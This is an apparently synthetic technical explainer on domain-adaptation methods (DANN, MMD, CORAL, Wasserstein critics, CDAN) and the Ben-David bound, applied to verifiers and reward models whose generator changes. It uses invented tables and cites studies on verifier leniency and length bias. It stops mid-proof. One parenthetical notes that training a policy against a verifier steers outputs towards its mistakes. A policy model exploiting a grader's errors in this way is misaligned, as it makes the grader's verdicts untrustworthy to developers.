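# Domain-invariant representations for reward models and verifiers: how alignment works and when it raises error

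## Why does a verifier face a domain adaptation problem?

Domain-invariant training is a family of methods for adapting a predictor trained on labelled data to work on unlabelled data. The network learns features whose distribution is the same in both sets, in the hope that a predictor fitted on the labelled set will then work on the other. Typical uses are in image recognition, where the labelled data might be synthetic pictures and the unlabelled data photographs. The training data for models that grade language model outputs similarly differs from the data they have to grade, so these methods look attractive there too.

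A verifier is a learned model that judges whether an output is correct, giving either a verdict or a score such as a probability. A reward model gives an output a scalar score and is usually trained on human preferences between pairs of outputs. The generator is the model that writes the outputs. In the simplest use of either model, the generator writes many solutions to one problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use verifiers to filter out bad outputs before anyone reads or trains on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, and training pushes the generator (now called the policy) towards outputs that score well.

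Training a verifier requires labelled outputs from some generator. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues briefly trained a generator on grade-school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier on the result. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions from the same generator. *HSRM* (2026), which describes a reward model built on a language model's hidden states, still does much the same, with 64 solutions per training problem. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that a small verifier could do well on a large generator's solutions, and suspected that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell that generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such heuristics do no harm while the generator stays the same.

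The policy that a reward model or verifier scores rarely stays the same for long. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure for reward models, in which people compare pairs of replies from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy then changes with every update, and its replies look less and less like the ones people compared. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a verifier of mathematical proofs. Experts scored a first batch of proofs from an earlier model not optimised for theorem proving. As the new generator improved, its proofs became harder to check, and the team had to label new ones to keep the verifier useful. In the last two rounds, an automated procedure replaced the human annotators.

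Retraining on new labels is a simple remedy that works. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, reports that retraining the reward model on each new batch of preferences improved its performance on that batch. Domain adaptation is for when new labels haven't arrived yet or are too expensive to collect.

### The problem in formal terms

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. For a verifier, X is the problem together with the generator's whole output, and Y is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. The source domain S is the distribution the labelled data came from, here the old generator's outputs. The target domain T is the distribution on which the verifier will be used, here the new generator's outputs.

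In unsupervised domain adaptation, which Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, set up in this way, the learner gets labelled pairs (x, y) from the source and only inputs x from the target. It chooses a feature map g, which turns each input into a representation Z = g(X), and a classifier h that predicts the label from Z. The goal is a low target error:

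ε_T = P_T( h(g(X)) ≠ Y )

The learner can't compute this quantity because it has no target labels. It can compute the error on the source and compare the inputs of the two domains. For a verifier, unlabelled target inputs are easy to collect, since anyone with access to the new generator can run it on a list of prompts. Domain-invariant training uses these inputs to make the distribution of Z the same in source and target. Here, "alignment" means matching these distributions, not making AI systems follow human intentions.

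Adaptation requires some link between the domains. If the new generator's outputs had nothing in common with the old one's, the old labels would not help the verifier judge them. The usual approaches differ in which properties they assume stay the same across domains.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), but the correct label for a given input stays the same, P_S(Y | X) = P_T(Y | X). For example, the old generator might have written terse prose, while the new one writes long solutions with headings. A solution that was correct when the old generator wrote it is still correct when the new one does.

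Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y), but the distribution of inputs under each label stays the same, P_S(X | Y) = P_T(X | Y). For a verifier, the label mix is the pass rate, the share of a generator's outputs that are correct. Pure label shift occurs, for example, when a developer balances the training set by randomly discarding wrong solutions until half of the remainder are correct, then runs the verifier on the same generator's raw output. The raw output contains a larger share of wrong solutions than the training set, but those solutions follow the same distribution as the wrong solutions in training.

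Conditional shift is a change in the relation between features Z and labels Y, so that P_S(Y | Z) ≠ P_T(Y | Z). If most of the old generator's mistakes were arithmetic errors, correct arithmetic was good evidence that a solution was correct. If a new generator rarely makes arithmetic errors but makes other kinds, a solution with the same feature value has a different probability of being correct.

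### From a 30% pass rate to 80%

Changing the generator can cause all of these at once. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on outputs from a generator with a 30% pass rate, then uses it on a newer generator with an 80% pass rate on the same problems. Suppose also that the only possible errors are arithmetic slips and overlooked cases. The counts below, per 100 outputs, are invented.

| | Old generator | New generator |
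|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong: arithmetic slip | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong: clean arithmetic, overlooked case | 10 | 18 |

Suppose the verifier's features encode only whether an output's arithmetic is clean. Its best rule on the old generator is to accept every output with clean arithmetic. That rule accepts 40 outputs from the old generator, 30 of them correct, and 98 from the new one, 80 of them correct.

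In feature space, the share of outputs with clean arithmetic has risen from 40% to 98%, the pass rate from 30% to 80%, and the probability that an output with clean arithmetic is correct from 75% to about 82%. Label shift doesn't describe this change, because it assumes that the distribution of features among wrong outputs stays the same, and the share of wrong outputs with clean arithmetic has risen from one in seven to nine in ten.

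The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 18%, which understates how much worse the verifier performs on the second generator. The true positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, is 100% on both generators, but the true negative rate, the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, falls from 86% to 10%. Filtering with the verifier raises the share of correct outputs from 30% to 75% on the first generator but only from 80% to 82% on the second, where it is hardly worth running.

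A perfect verifier would accept 30% of the old outputs and 80% of the new ones. If training gives the features the same distribution in both domains, the verifier must accept the same share of outputs in each, so it must make some errors.

The rule for correctness, however, has not changed. A solution is correct if its arithmetic is right and it covers every case, whichever model wrote it. If X contains the problem and the full solution, then correctness depends on X alone, P(Y | X) is the same for both generators, and the shift is pure covariate shift. The conditional shift appeared only when the feature map dropped the information about overlooked cases. Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that covariate shift is not robust to feature transformation, so it can be a reasonable assumption for the raw text but fail for the features that domain-invariant training works on.

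Covariate shift in the full input is a plausible starting assumption for tasks with objective correctness, such as maths problems with known answers or code with fixed tests. It requires the labelling rule to stay fixed. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by final answer, so some with flawed reasoning counted as correct. This rule is still a fixed function of the text, but a developer who later switches to grading every step changes the function.

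Human preferences are less clear-cut, since they depend on who is asked. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless assume that the probability of preferring one reply to another, given the prompt and both replies, is the same whichever policy wrote them. In the weights they use to correct for the policy's drift, this probability stands in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. They interpret the failure of reward models during reinforcement learning as covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the true human reward function lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent. The reward model then has to settle for an approximation, and the best approximation on the old replies is generally not the best one on the new replies. More old data doesn't cure this. The verifier that registers only arithmetic is in the same position: a million more labelled outputs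 from the old generator would leave its rule exactly as it was. (Training a policy against the verifier makes matters worse still, because it steers the outputs towards the verifier's mistakes.)

### How real verifiers fare on stronger generators

The invented table exaggerates, though perhaps only slightly. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used each of 15 language models (GPT-4o and 14 open ones) as both a generator and a verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one testing college-level knowledge and three testing reasoning in natural language. Every model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, which gave an estimate of its pass rate. The verifier received a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

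A fair comparison between generators must control for problem difficulty, because a weak generator fails on easy problems and a strong one mostly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the true negative rate only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and the true positive rate only where every generator had produced at least one correct one. For each problem, they drew one such solution per generator, and they averaged the results over eight rounds of drawing. This removes the effect of pass rate, so the comparison reflects how the generators' wrong solutions differ on the same problems.

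A verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, can depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions. In mathematics, a verifier built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a true negative rate of 0.68 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 0.17 on solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. True positive rates were high almost everywhere and rose slightly with stronger generators. The decline in true negative rates appeared for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas, so leniency between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which share a developer, is unlikely to explain it. Pure label shift can't explain it either, because a fixed verifier would then reject the same share of wrong solutions whichever model wrote them.

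Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of error that stronger generators make. In their case studies, a strong generator overlooks something early on and then reasons consistently from the mistake, while a weak one contradicts itself or miscalculates. To check this at scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in solutions from stronger generators. Some of the labels will be wrong because a language model produced them, but the trend is clear.

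The study doesn't show how much a *trained* verifier loses when its generator is replaced. Zhou and colleagues prompted their verifiers rather than training them on any one generator's outputs, so there was no source domain in the formal sense. The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may mean that a strong model's errors are hard for any verifier of that ability to spot. Domain adaptation can't fix that, and could at best recover the part of the loss that comes from training on a different generator.

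Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, come closer to isolating that part. They trained judges on the outputs of weak generators, with pass rates of 17% to 26% on olympiad-style maths problems, and tested them on strong generators, with pass rates of 42% to 50%. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution from a pair in both orders. Their largest judge, in its best version, scored 71.4% on pairs from weak generators and 65.2% on pairs from strong ones. When they trained it on strong generators' outputs instead, it scored 71.1% on the strong pairs, recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy. The untrained model also did slightly worse on the strong pairs, 38.0% against 40.8%, which suggests that those pairs are inherently a bit harder.

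The pattern held for all nine combinations of model and training method on these problems, but the benefit of fresh labels ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, so the pass rate did not contribute to these losses. In the example of the two generators, the rise in pass rate from 30% to 80% would add to the loss.

A much larger drop appears under less controlled conditions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade frontier models' proofs step by step. One trained step-checker scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark, but 37.3 on these proofs. The problems were also harder, so the change in generators can't explain the whole drop. Weak verifiers marked nearly every step correct, which is a familiar failure.

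*AutoPyVerifier* (2026), however, describes verifiers that are small executable programs, learned from the outputs of GPT-4.1. They often worked well on the outputs of other models, with gains of up to 54.4 points in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This is probably because a program that tests the requirements of the task itself depends little on the habits of a particular generator. A verifier whose features retain the information that determines correctness may lose much less accuracy on a new generator's outputs than one that learned to look for arithmetic slips.

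## How does alignment of representations work, and what theorem is it based on?

The usual justification for aligning source and target features is a theorem from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006). Most of the alignment algorithms date from 2014 to 2018. By the time of *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018), most recent adaptation methods relied on alignment.

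### The domain-adversarial neural network

The best-known algorithm is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It adds a domain discriminator q to the feature map g (here called the feature extractor) and the classifier h (the label head). The discriminator takes the features z = g(x) and outputs the probability that x came from the target domain.

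In a verifier, g could be a language model without its final layer, h a small layer that outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and q another small network that predicts which generator wrote the solution. Only g and h remain in use after training.

There are two losses. The label loss is the usual one for a classifier, averaged over the labelled source examples:

L_label = mean over source of [ −log(probability that h gives to the true label) ]

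The domain loss measures how badly the discriminator separates the domains, and needs no correctness labels:

L_domain = mean over source of [ −log(1 − q(z)) ] + mean over target of [ −log q(z) ]

DANN combines them into one objective with a weight α:

E(g, h, q) = L_label(g, h) − α · L_domain(g, q)

Training minimises E over g and h and maximises it over q. Because the domain loss has a minus sign in E, maximising E over q minimises the domain loss, so the discriminator gets better at separating the domains. Meanwhile, g changes in the direction that increases the domain loss. With α = 0, the features come from ordinary training on the source.

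Standard training software updates every parameter to reduce a single loss, but here g has to increase a loss that q reduces. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between g and q. The layer copies z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α on the backward pass, before the gradient reaches g. The layer has no parameters to learn, and a developer can add it to almost any network.

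One training step looks like this:

```
draw m labelled outputs (x, y) from the old generator
draw m unlabelled outputs x' from the new generator

z  = g(x)
z' = g(x')

L_label  = mean( cross_entropy(h(z), y) )
L_domain = mean( -log(1 - q(z)) ) + mean( -log q(z') )

compute all gradients, then update with step size s:
  h  <-  h - s * dL_label/dh
  q  <-  q - s * dL_domain/dq
  g  <-  g - s * ( dL_label/dg - alpha * dL_domain/dg )
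```

Only the minus sign inside the last line distinguishes this from training two classifiers on shared features.

Suppose the new generator writes headings and the old one doesn't. The discriminator soon learns to use the part of z that encodes headings, and the reversed gradient weakens that part. This doesn't make correctness harder to predict, since headings have no bearing on it. In the invented example of the two generators, however, clean arithmetic also separates the domains, because it is much more common in the new outputs. The reversed gradient pushes g to drop that information too, while the label loss pushes g to keep it, and the outcome depends on α.

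In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues gradually raised the weight α from 0 towards 1 using the formula 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. α is about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The slow start keeps an untrained discriminator's noisy gradients from disturbing the features.

Choosing α is hard without target labels to test on. For their text experiments, Ganin and colleagues trained a classifier for each candidate setting and used it to label the target inputs. They trained a second classifier from target to source, using the predicted labels, and kept the settings whose second classifier best predicted held-out source labels.

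### What equilibrium would mean

For fixed features, the discriminator with the lowest possible loss is

q(z) = p_T(z) / ( p_S(z) + p_T(z) )

where p_S and p_T are the densities of the features in the source and the target. With this discriminator, the domain loss equals 2 log 2 − 2 JS(p_S, p_T). JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. By raising the domain loss, g therefore lowers the divergence between the domains. If the features align perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half for every input, which is no better than tossing a coin.

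With a finite α, training can settle on a compromise in which the domains still differ somewhat, because removing the difference would reduce accuracy on the source too much. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) also warn in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* that two distributions may still differ even when the discriminator performs at chance level. The discriminator network may be too small, or the optimiser may have failed to find the difference.

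DANN often worked well on images. When Ganin and colleagues trained a network on synthetic house numbers and tested it on photographs of real ones, DANN raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, compared with 92.2% for a network trained on labelled photographs. DANN also raised accuracy from 52.3% to 76.7% for a network trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on the same digits blended into colour photographs. But it gave no improvement for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, where accuracy without adaptation was only about 25%.

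DANN's gains were much smaller on text than on digits. Ganin and colleagues trained a shallow DANN on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested whether it could predict which reviews of another type were favourable. Over 12 pairs of product types, DANN beat an ordinary network on nine and tied on one, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. The gain rose to about one point when both networks used features that an autoencoder had learned from unlabelled reviews in the two domains. These were small networks working on word counts, so the result is weak evidence about a verifier built on a language model, but the large gains on digits are still a poor guide to what a developer should expect on text.

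### Other measures of the gap

DANN is one case of a more general recipe:

minimise over g and h: L_label(g, h) + α · Dist( P_S(Z), P_T(Z) )

The main variants differ in the distance they use.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares averages. It maps every feature vector into a larger space through a function φ and measures the distance between the two domains' means there:

MMD² = ‖ E_S[φ(z)] − E_T[φ(z)] ‖²

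In practice nobody has to compute φ. A kernel k(z, z′), which scores how similar two feature vectors are, gives the same number:

MMD² = E[k(z_S, z_S′)] + E[k(z_T, z_T′)] − 2 E[k(z_S, z_T)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each domain, and the last is twice the average similarity across domains. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the terms cancel. Early deep-learning methods applied MMD to the last hidden layer or to several layers near the output. MMD needs neither a second network nor adversarial training. However, according to Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) in *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, such simple measures are typically too weak for the complicated distributions in real data.

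Covariance matching is simpler still. Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016) computes the covariance matrix of the features in each domain, C_S and C_T, and penalises the squared difference between their entries:

L_CORAL = ‖ C_S − C_T ‖²_F / (4k²)

Here k is the number of features and the subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that the method is limited to second-order statistics. This can matter a good deal for a verifier. For example, if a single binary feature is 1 for 30% of the old outputs and 70% of the new ones, its variance is 0.21 in both domains, so the CORAL loss is zero even though the distributions are far apart.

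The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use an equivalent form that a network can estimate:

W₁(P_S, P_T) = max over f of ( E_S[f(z)] − E_T[f(z)] )

The maximum runs over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning functions whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. A network called a critic plays the part of f. Unlike a discriminator, it outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. A gradient penalty keeps it approximately 1-Lipschitz, and the full objective is

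min over g, h of { L_label + α · max over f of [ mean_S f(z) − mean_T f(z) − γ · (‖∇f(ẑ)‖ − 1)² ] }

The training loop evaluates the penalty at the source features, at the target features, and at random points ẑ on the lines between them. Each step first updates the critic several times, then updates h and g once. The penalty applies only to the critic's updates, so γ is zero when h and g are updated.

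Shen and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because DANN's gradient can vanish. If every source feature sits at 0 and every target feature at 5, a discriminator can separate them almost perfectly. Its output then barely changes when g moves a feature slightly, so g gets almost no signal. The Wasserstein distance is 5, and it falls steadily as the two groups move closer. A verifier could easily face the same problem with two generators that have distinctive styles. Researchers have since trained reward models with the same kind of critic.

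Conditional adversarial networks, or CDAN, keep DANN's discriminator but change its input. Aligning all features in one pool can match correct solutions from one generator with wrong solutions from the other. Long and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the outer product of the features and the classifier's predictions:

T(z, ŷ) = z ⊗ ŷ

If a verifier gives a solution probability p of being correct, then ŷ = (p, 1 − p) and the discriminator receives the two vectors pz and (1 − p)z. Solutions that look correct contribute mostly through the first vector, and solutions that look wrong mostly through the second. The product of ŷ and z grows with the number of classes, so Long and colleagues replace it with a random projection when it has more than 4,096 entries. An optional refinement gives more weight to examples on which the classifier is confident.

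CDAN needs labels but has to use predictions instead, and these can be wrong. In the example, the old verifier accepts the new generator's 18 wrong solutions with clean arithmetic, so CDAN would treat them as correct when aligning them. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) raises a more basic objection by proving that the objectives of CDAN and DANN are equal when the discriminator is unlimited. The prediction is the same function of z in both domains, so it gives such a discriminator no information beyond z. Any practical advantage of CDAN must then come from the limits of real discriminators and their training.

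These methods are still in use, often in nearly their original form. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies DANN and CDAN to recordings from different devices, and *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses Deep CORAL. Astronomers use the Wasserstein method, as in *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding* (2024). *IDAL* (2025) builds a newer method for natural images on CDAN's discriminator. For text, *UDALM* (2021) instead adapts its model through language modelling.

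### The bound

Ben-David and colleagues wanted to know what source error and unlabelled data can reveal about target error. Later papers mostly rely on the version in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). Let H be a class of predictors that output 0 or 1, for instance all the label heads that training could produce on a fixed set of features. Then every h in H satisfies

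ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ*

The first term is the error on the source. The last is the joint error of the best single predictor in the class:

λ* = min over h′ in H of [ ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) ]

The middle term measures how far apart the domains are, but only in ways that matter to predictors in H. Take any two of them, h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap over all such pairs:

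d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the predictor that attains λ*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

By the definition of the divergence, the two can't disagree much more often on the target than on the source:

P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

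And on the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Chaining the three inequalities gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ*. The first and third steps apply the triangle inequality to disagreement, treating it as a distance. The argument does not require covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes between domains, λ* reflects the change.

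### How a discriminator estimates the divergence

The link to DANN runs through a simpler quantity, the H-divergence, which looks at single predictors instead of pairs:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of | P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1) |

Now use h as a domain discriminator that outputs 1 for "target". Its error rate on target inputs is 1 − P_T(h = 1), and its error rate on source inputs is P_S(h = 1). If err is the average of the two, then P_T(h = 1) − P_S(h = 1) = 1 − 2·err. The best discriminator in the class therefore gives the divergence directly (provided that the class also contains the opposite of each predictor):

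d_H = 2(1 − 2·err)

The divergence is 0 when the discriminator is at chance, with an error of one half, and reaches its maximum of 2 when the discriminator is perfect. In the example of the two generators, the best discriminator on the arithmetic feature labels an output "new" whenever its arithmetic is clean. It is wrong on 40% of the old outputs and 2% of the new ones, an average of 21%, so the divergence is 1.16.

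A trained discriminator can underestimate the divergence between domains. Ben-David and colleagues point out that its error gives only a lower bound on the H-divergence, because a better discriminator might exist. The H-divergence of their linear classifiers is itself a lower bound on the d_HΔH that the theorem needs. A guarantee would need an upper bound, which is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

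The guarantee also has a price for finite samples. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, it holds with probability 1 − δ after adding

4 · √( (2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of the capacity of H. In their experiments on product reviews, v was 1,601 and m a little over 5,000, which puts this term at more than 9. An error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say plainly that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and use the theorem as a guide to which quantities matter.

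The theorem has some support as a guide. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues adapted a part-of-speech tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, a discriminator separated the domains easily (an estimated divergence of 1.80), and the target error was 25.3%. Random projections of those features cut the divergence to 0.22 but raised the training loss from 0.003 to 0.254, and the target error rose to 56.1%. A method that grouped words by how they were used in both domains had a divergence of 0.21 and a training loss of 0.07. Its target error was the lowest of the three at 21.6%, though not much lower than with the original features.

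In the experiments of Ganin and colleagues, autoencoder features made the domains easier to tell apart than raw word counts did, yet they improved accuracy on the target. This is consistent with the theorem, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict the theory. The theorem gives only an upper limit on target error, and better features can lower the other two terms in that limit. The result does show that a smaller divergence and a smaller target error need not go together.

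### The term that needs target labels

Domain-invariant training tries to reduce the first two terms of the bound. It uses the label loss as a proxy for the source error and the domain loss as a proxy for the divergence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole family of methods this way. The training objective has no term for λ*.

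Omitting λ* is unavoidable without target labels, because λ* includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ* accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They argued that λ* was small enough to ignore for product reviews, because there is probably a single sentiment classifier that works well for all products. A similar argument is plausible for a verifier that reads the full text of a solution, as long as the rule for correctness stays fixed and H can express it.

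That argument applies to the input X, and DANN works on the features Z. The original theorem takes the representation as given, whereas DANN keeps changing it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, work out what follows. Once training has fixed a feature map g, the only available predictors are those that act through g. These are a subset of all the predictors the network could have expressed. A maximum over a subset can't be larger than the maximum over the whole set, and a minimum can't be smaller. So, compared with the full class on the raw inputs, the divergence can only stay the same or fall, and the best joint error can only stay the same or rise:

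d(features) ≤ d(inputs), but λ*(features) ≥ λ*(inputs)

The invented generators show how large this effect can be. The table compares three sets of features. H contains every possible rule on the features, and the verifier uses whichever rule is best on the old generator.

| Features encode | Source error | ½ divergence | λ* | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and overlooked cases | 0% | 58% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
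| Arithmetic only | 10% | 58% | 28% | 96% | 18% |
| Nothing (same vector for every output) | 30% | 0% | 90% | 120% | 80% |

A developer without target labels sees only the first two numeric columns. Their sum is 58% for the perfect features, 68% for the arithmetic-only features, and 30% for features that encode nothing. Minimising that sum would select the worst verifier of the three, which rejects every solution. The theorem holds in all three rows, but the harm from this choice appears only in the column the developer can't see.

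A smaller α would avoid this failure, because the empty features have high source error. But Johansson et al. and Zhao et al. both construct cases in which the source error and the divergence are zero and the target error is as high as possible.

Replacing the divergence doesn't remove the problem. Xian and colleagues state the corresponding bound for the Wasserstein distance, for heads that output a probability and are L-Lipschitz:

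ε_T(h∘g) ≤ ε_S(h∘g) + 2L · W₁( P_S(Z), P_T(Z) ) + λ*_g

Here ε is the expected error when the predictor's output is the probability of answering 1, and the subscript on λ*_g shows that it depends on the feature map. If some target labels are available, Xian and colleagues suggest adding a loss on them to the training objective, which helps keep λ*_g low. For a verifier, that means grading at least a sample of the new generator's outputs.

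## Why can aligned features and low source error still fail?

A verifier can have perfectly aligned features and make no errors on the old generator's outputs, yet misjudge every output of the new one, even when both generators have the same pass rate. In the two main examples below, half of the inputs in each domain have label 1, so the errors don't come from unequal pass rates, which force extra error on aligned features.

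### Two ways to fold a line

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number x. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 when x > −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 when x < 3/2. A classifier on the raw input that outputs 1 when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so the best joint error λ* is zero.

The feature map shifts the source one unit to the right and the target one unit to the left:

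g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and x − 1 for x > 0

Both domains now have features uniform on (0, 1), so any distance between the two distributions is zero. But the source label is 1 when z > 1/2, and the target label is 1 when z < 1/2. For example, x = −0.25 and x = 1.75 both become z = 0.75, and their labels are 1 and 0. Whatever a predictor answers at 0.75, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true all along the interval, so for every predictor h,

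ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) = 1

Here, a predictor's source and target errors add up to 100%, so a predictor with no source error is wrong on the whole target. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound only limits the target error to at most 100%.

Alignment would have worked if g had mirrored the source, with g(x) = −x for x ≤ 0, and shifted the target as before. The features would again be uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, but the label would be 1 exactly when z < 1/2 in both, so one predictor could be correct on both. Source error and divergence are zero for either fold, so a training objective built from those two quantities does not favor the fold that works.

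### Length or reasoning

Johansson and colleagues reach the same result with a feature map that is allowed to keep only one of two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when x₂ > 0. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

Each coordinate is uniform on (−1, 1) in both domains, so a map that keeps only one of them aligns the domains perfectly. If the map keeps x₂, the rule "1 if x₂ > 0" is right everywhere. If it keeps x₁, the rule "1 if x₁ < 0" is right on the whole source, where x₁ is negative exactly when x₂ is positive. The same rule is always wrong on the target, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

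To turn this into a verifier, let x₂ be the soundness of a solution's reasoning and x₁ its brevity. The old generator's sound solutions are long and its flawed ones short, while the new generator has the opposite habit. Per 100 outputs:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Long, sound | 50 | 0 |
| Short, sound | 0 | 50 |
| Long, flawed | 0 | 50 |
| Short, flawed | 50 | 0 |

A verifier that accepts long solutions makes no mistakes on the old generator's solutions, but it rejects every correct solution from the new generator and accepts every incorrect one.

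Such a reversal is plausible. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) sampled many solutions from language models of that time and took a majority vote on the answer. Accuracy was highest when only the solutions with the most steps were counted. In contrast, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that, among reasoning models from around the start of 2025, longer responses were more often wrong on six mathematics benchmarks. Harder problems presumably explain some of this, since they tend to lead to longer answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing responses to the same problem, and wrong responses were still longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for another.

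There is also good evidence that reward models respond to length. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Padding steps by duplication or wordy rewriting raised their scores, even though meaning and correctness stayed the same. Correcting for length raised the accuracy of picking one solution out of 16 from 44.8% to 49.2% on one benchmark, and the chosen solutions became over 40% shorter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

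In real data, length never predicts correctness perfectly, so a length rule would make some errors on the source. Those errors steer training away from length only if the network can predict correctness more accurately by judging soundness. If judging soundness gives the right label 75% of the time and a length rule gives it 80% of the time, the label loss favours length.

Alignment can weaken a shortcut when the shortcut's overall frequency differs between domains. For example, if the new generator's solutions were much longer overall, the reversed gradient would weaken the length feature. In the table, half of the solutions are long in both domains, so the discriminator can't use length to tell the domains apart. The verifier is wrong because the relation between length and correctness changes, and alignment does not correct a shortcut when only that relation changes.

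### Merged inputs

Both failures arise because the feature map gives the same features to inputs with different labels. Covariate shift can then fail for the features even if it holds for the full input, as it did for the verifier that registered only arithmetic. Johansson and colleagues show why: in feature space, the probability of a label is an average over all the inputs that share a feature value:

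P_T(Y = 1 | z) = average of P(Y = 1 | x) over all x with g(x) = z, weighted by p_T(x)

The source formula weights by p_S(x), so the two averages can differ even though P(Y | x) has not changed. In the table, the value "long" covers both sound and flawed solutions. The old generator's long solutions are all sound and the new generator's are all flawed, so the probability that a long solution is correct falls from 1 to 0. Only an invertible map rules out such a change for every possible pair of domains.

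Merging inputs is harmless when they share a label. A map that keeps only soundness, for example, merges long and short solutions that have the same label. Domain-invariant training must merge inputs to hide differences between generators, but the domain loss depends on whether both domains supply the merged inputs in equal proportion, not on whether those inputs share a label.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound with a separate term for this problem. Let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the probabilities that Y = 1 given the features z, in the source and the target. A version that holds for any predictor h is

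ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + TV(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The proof needs two inequalities:

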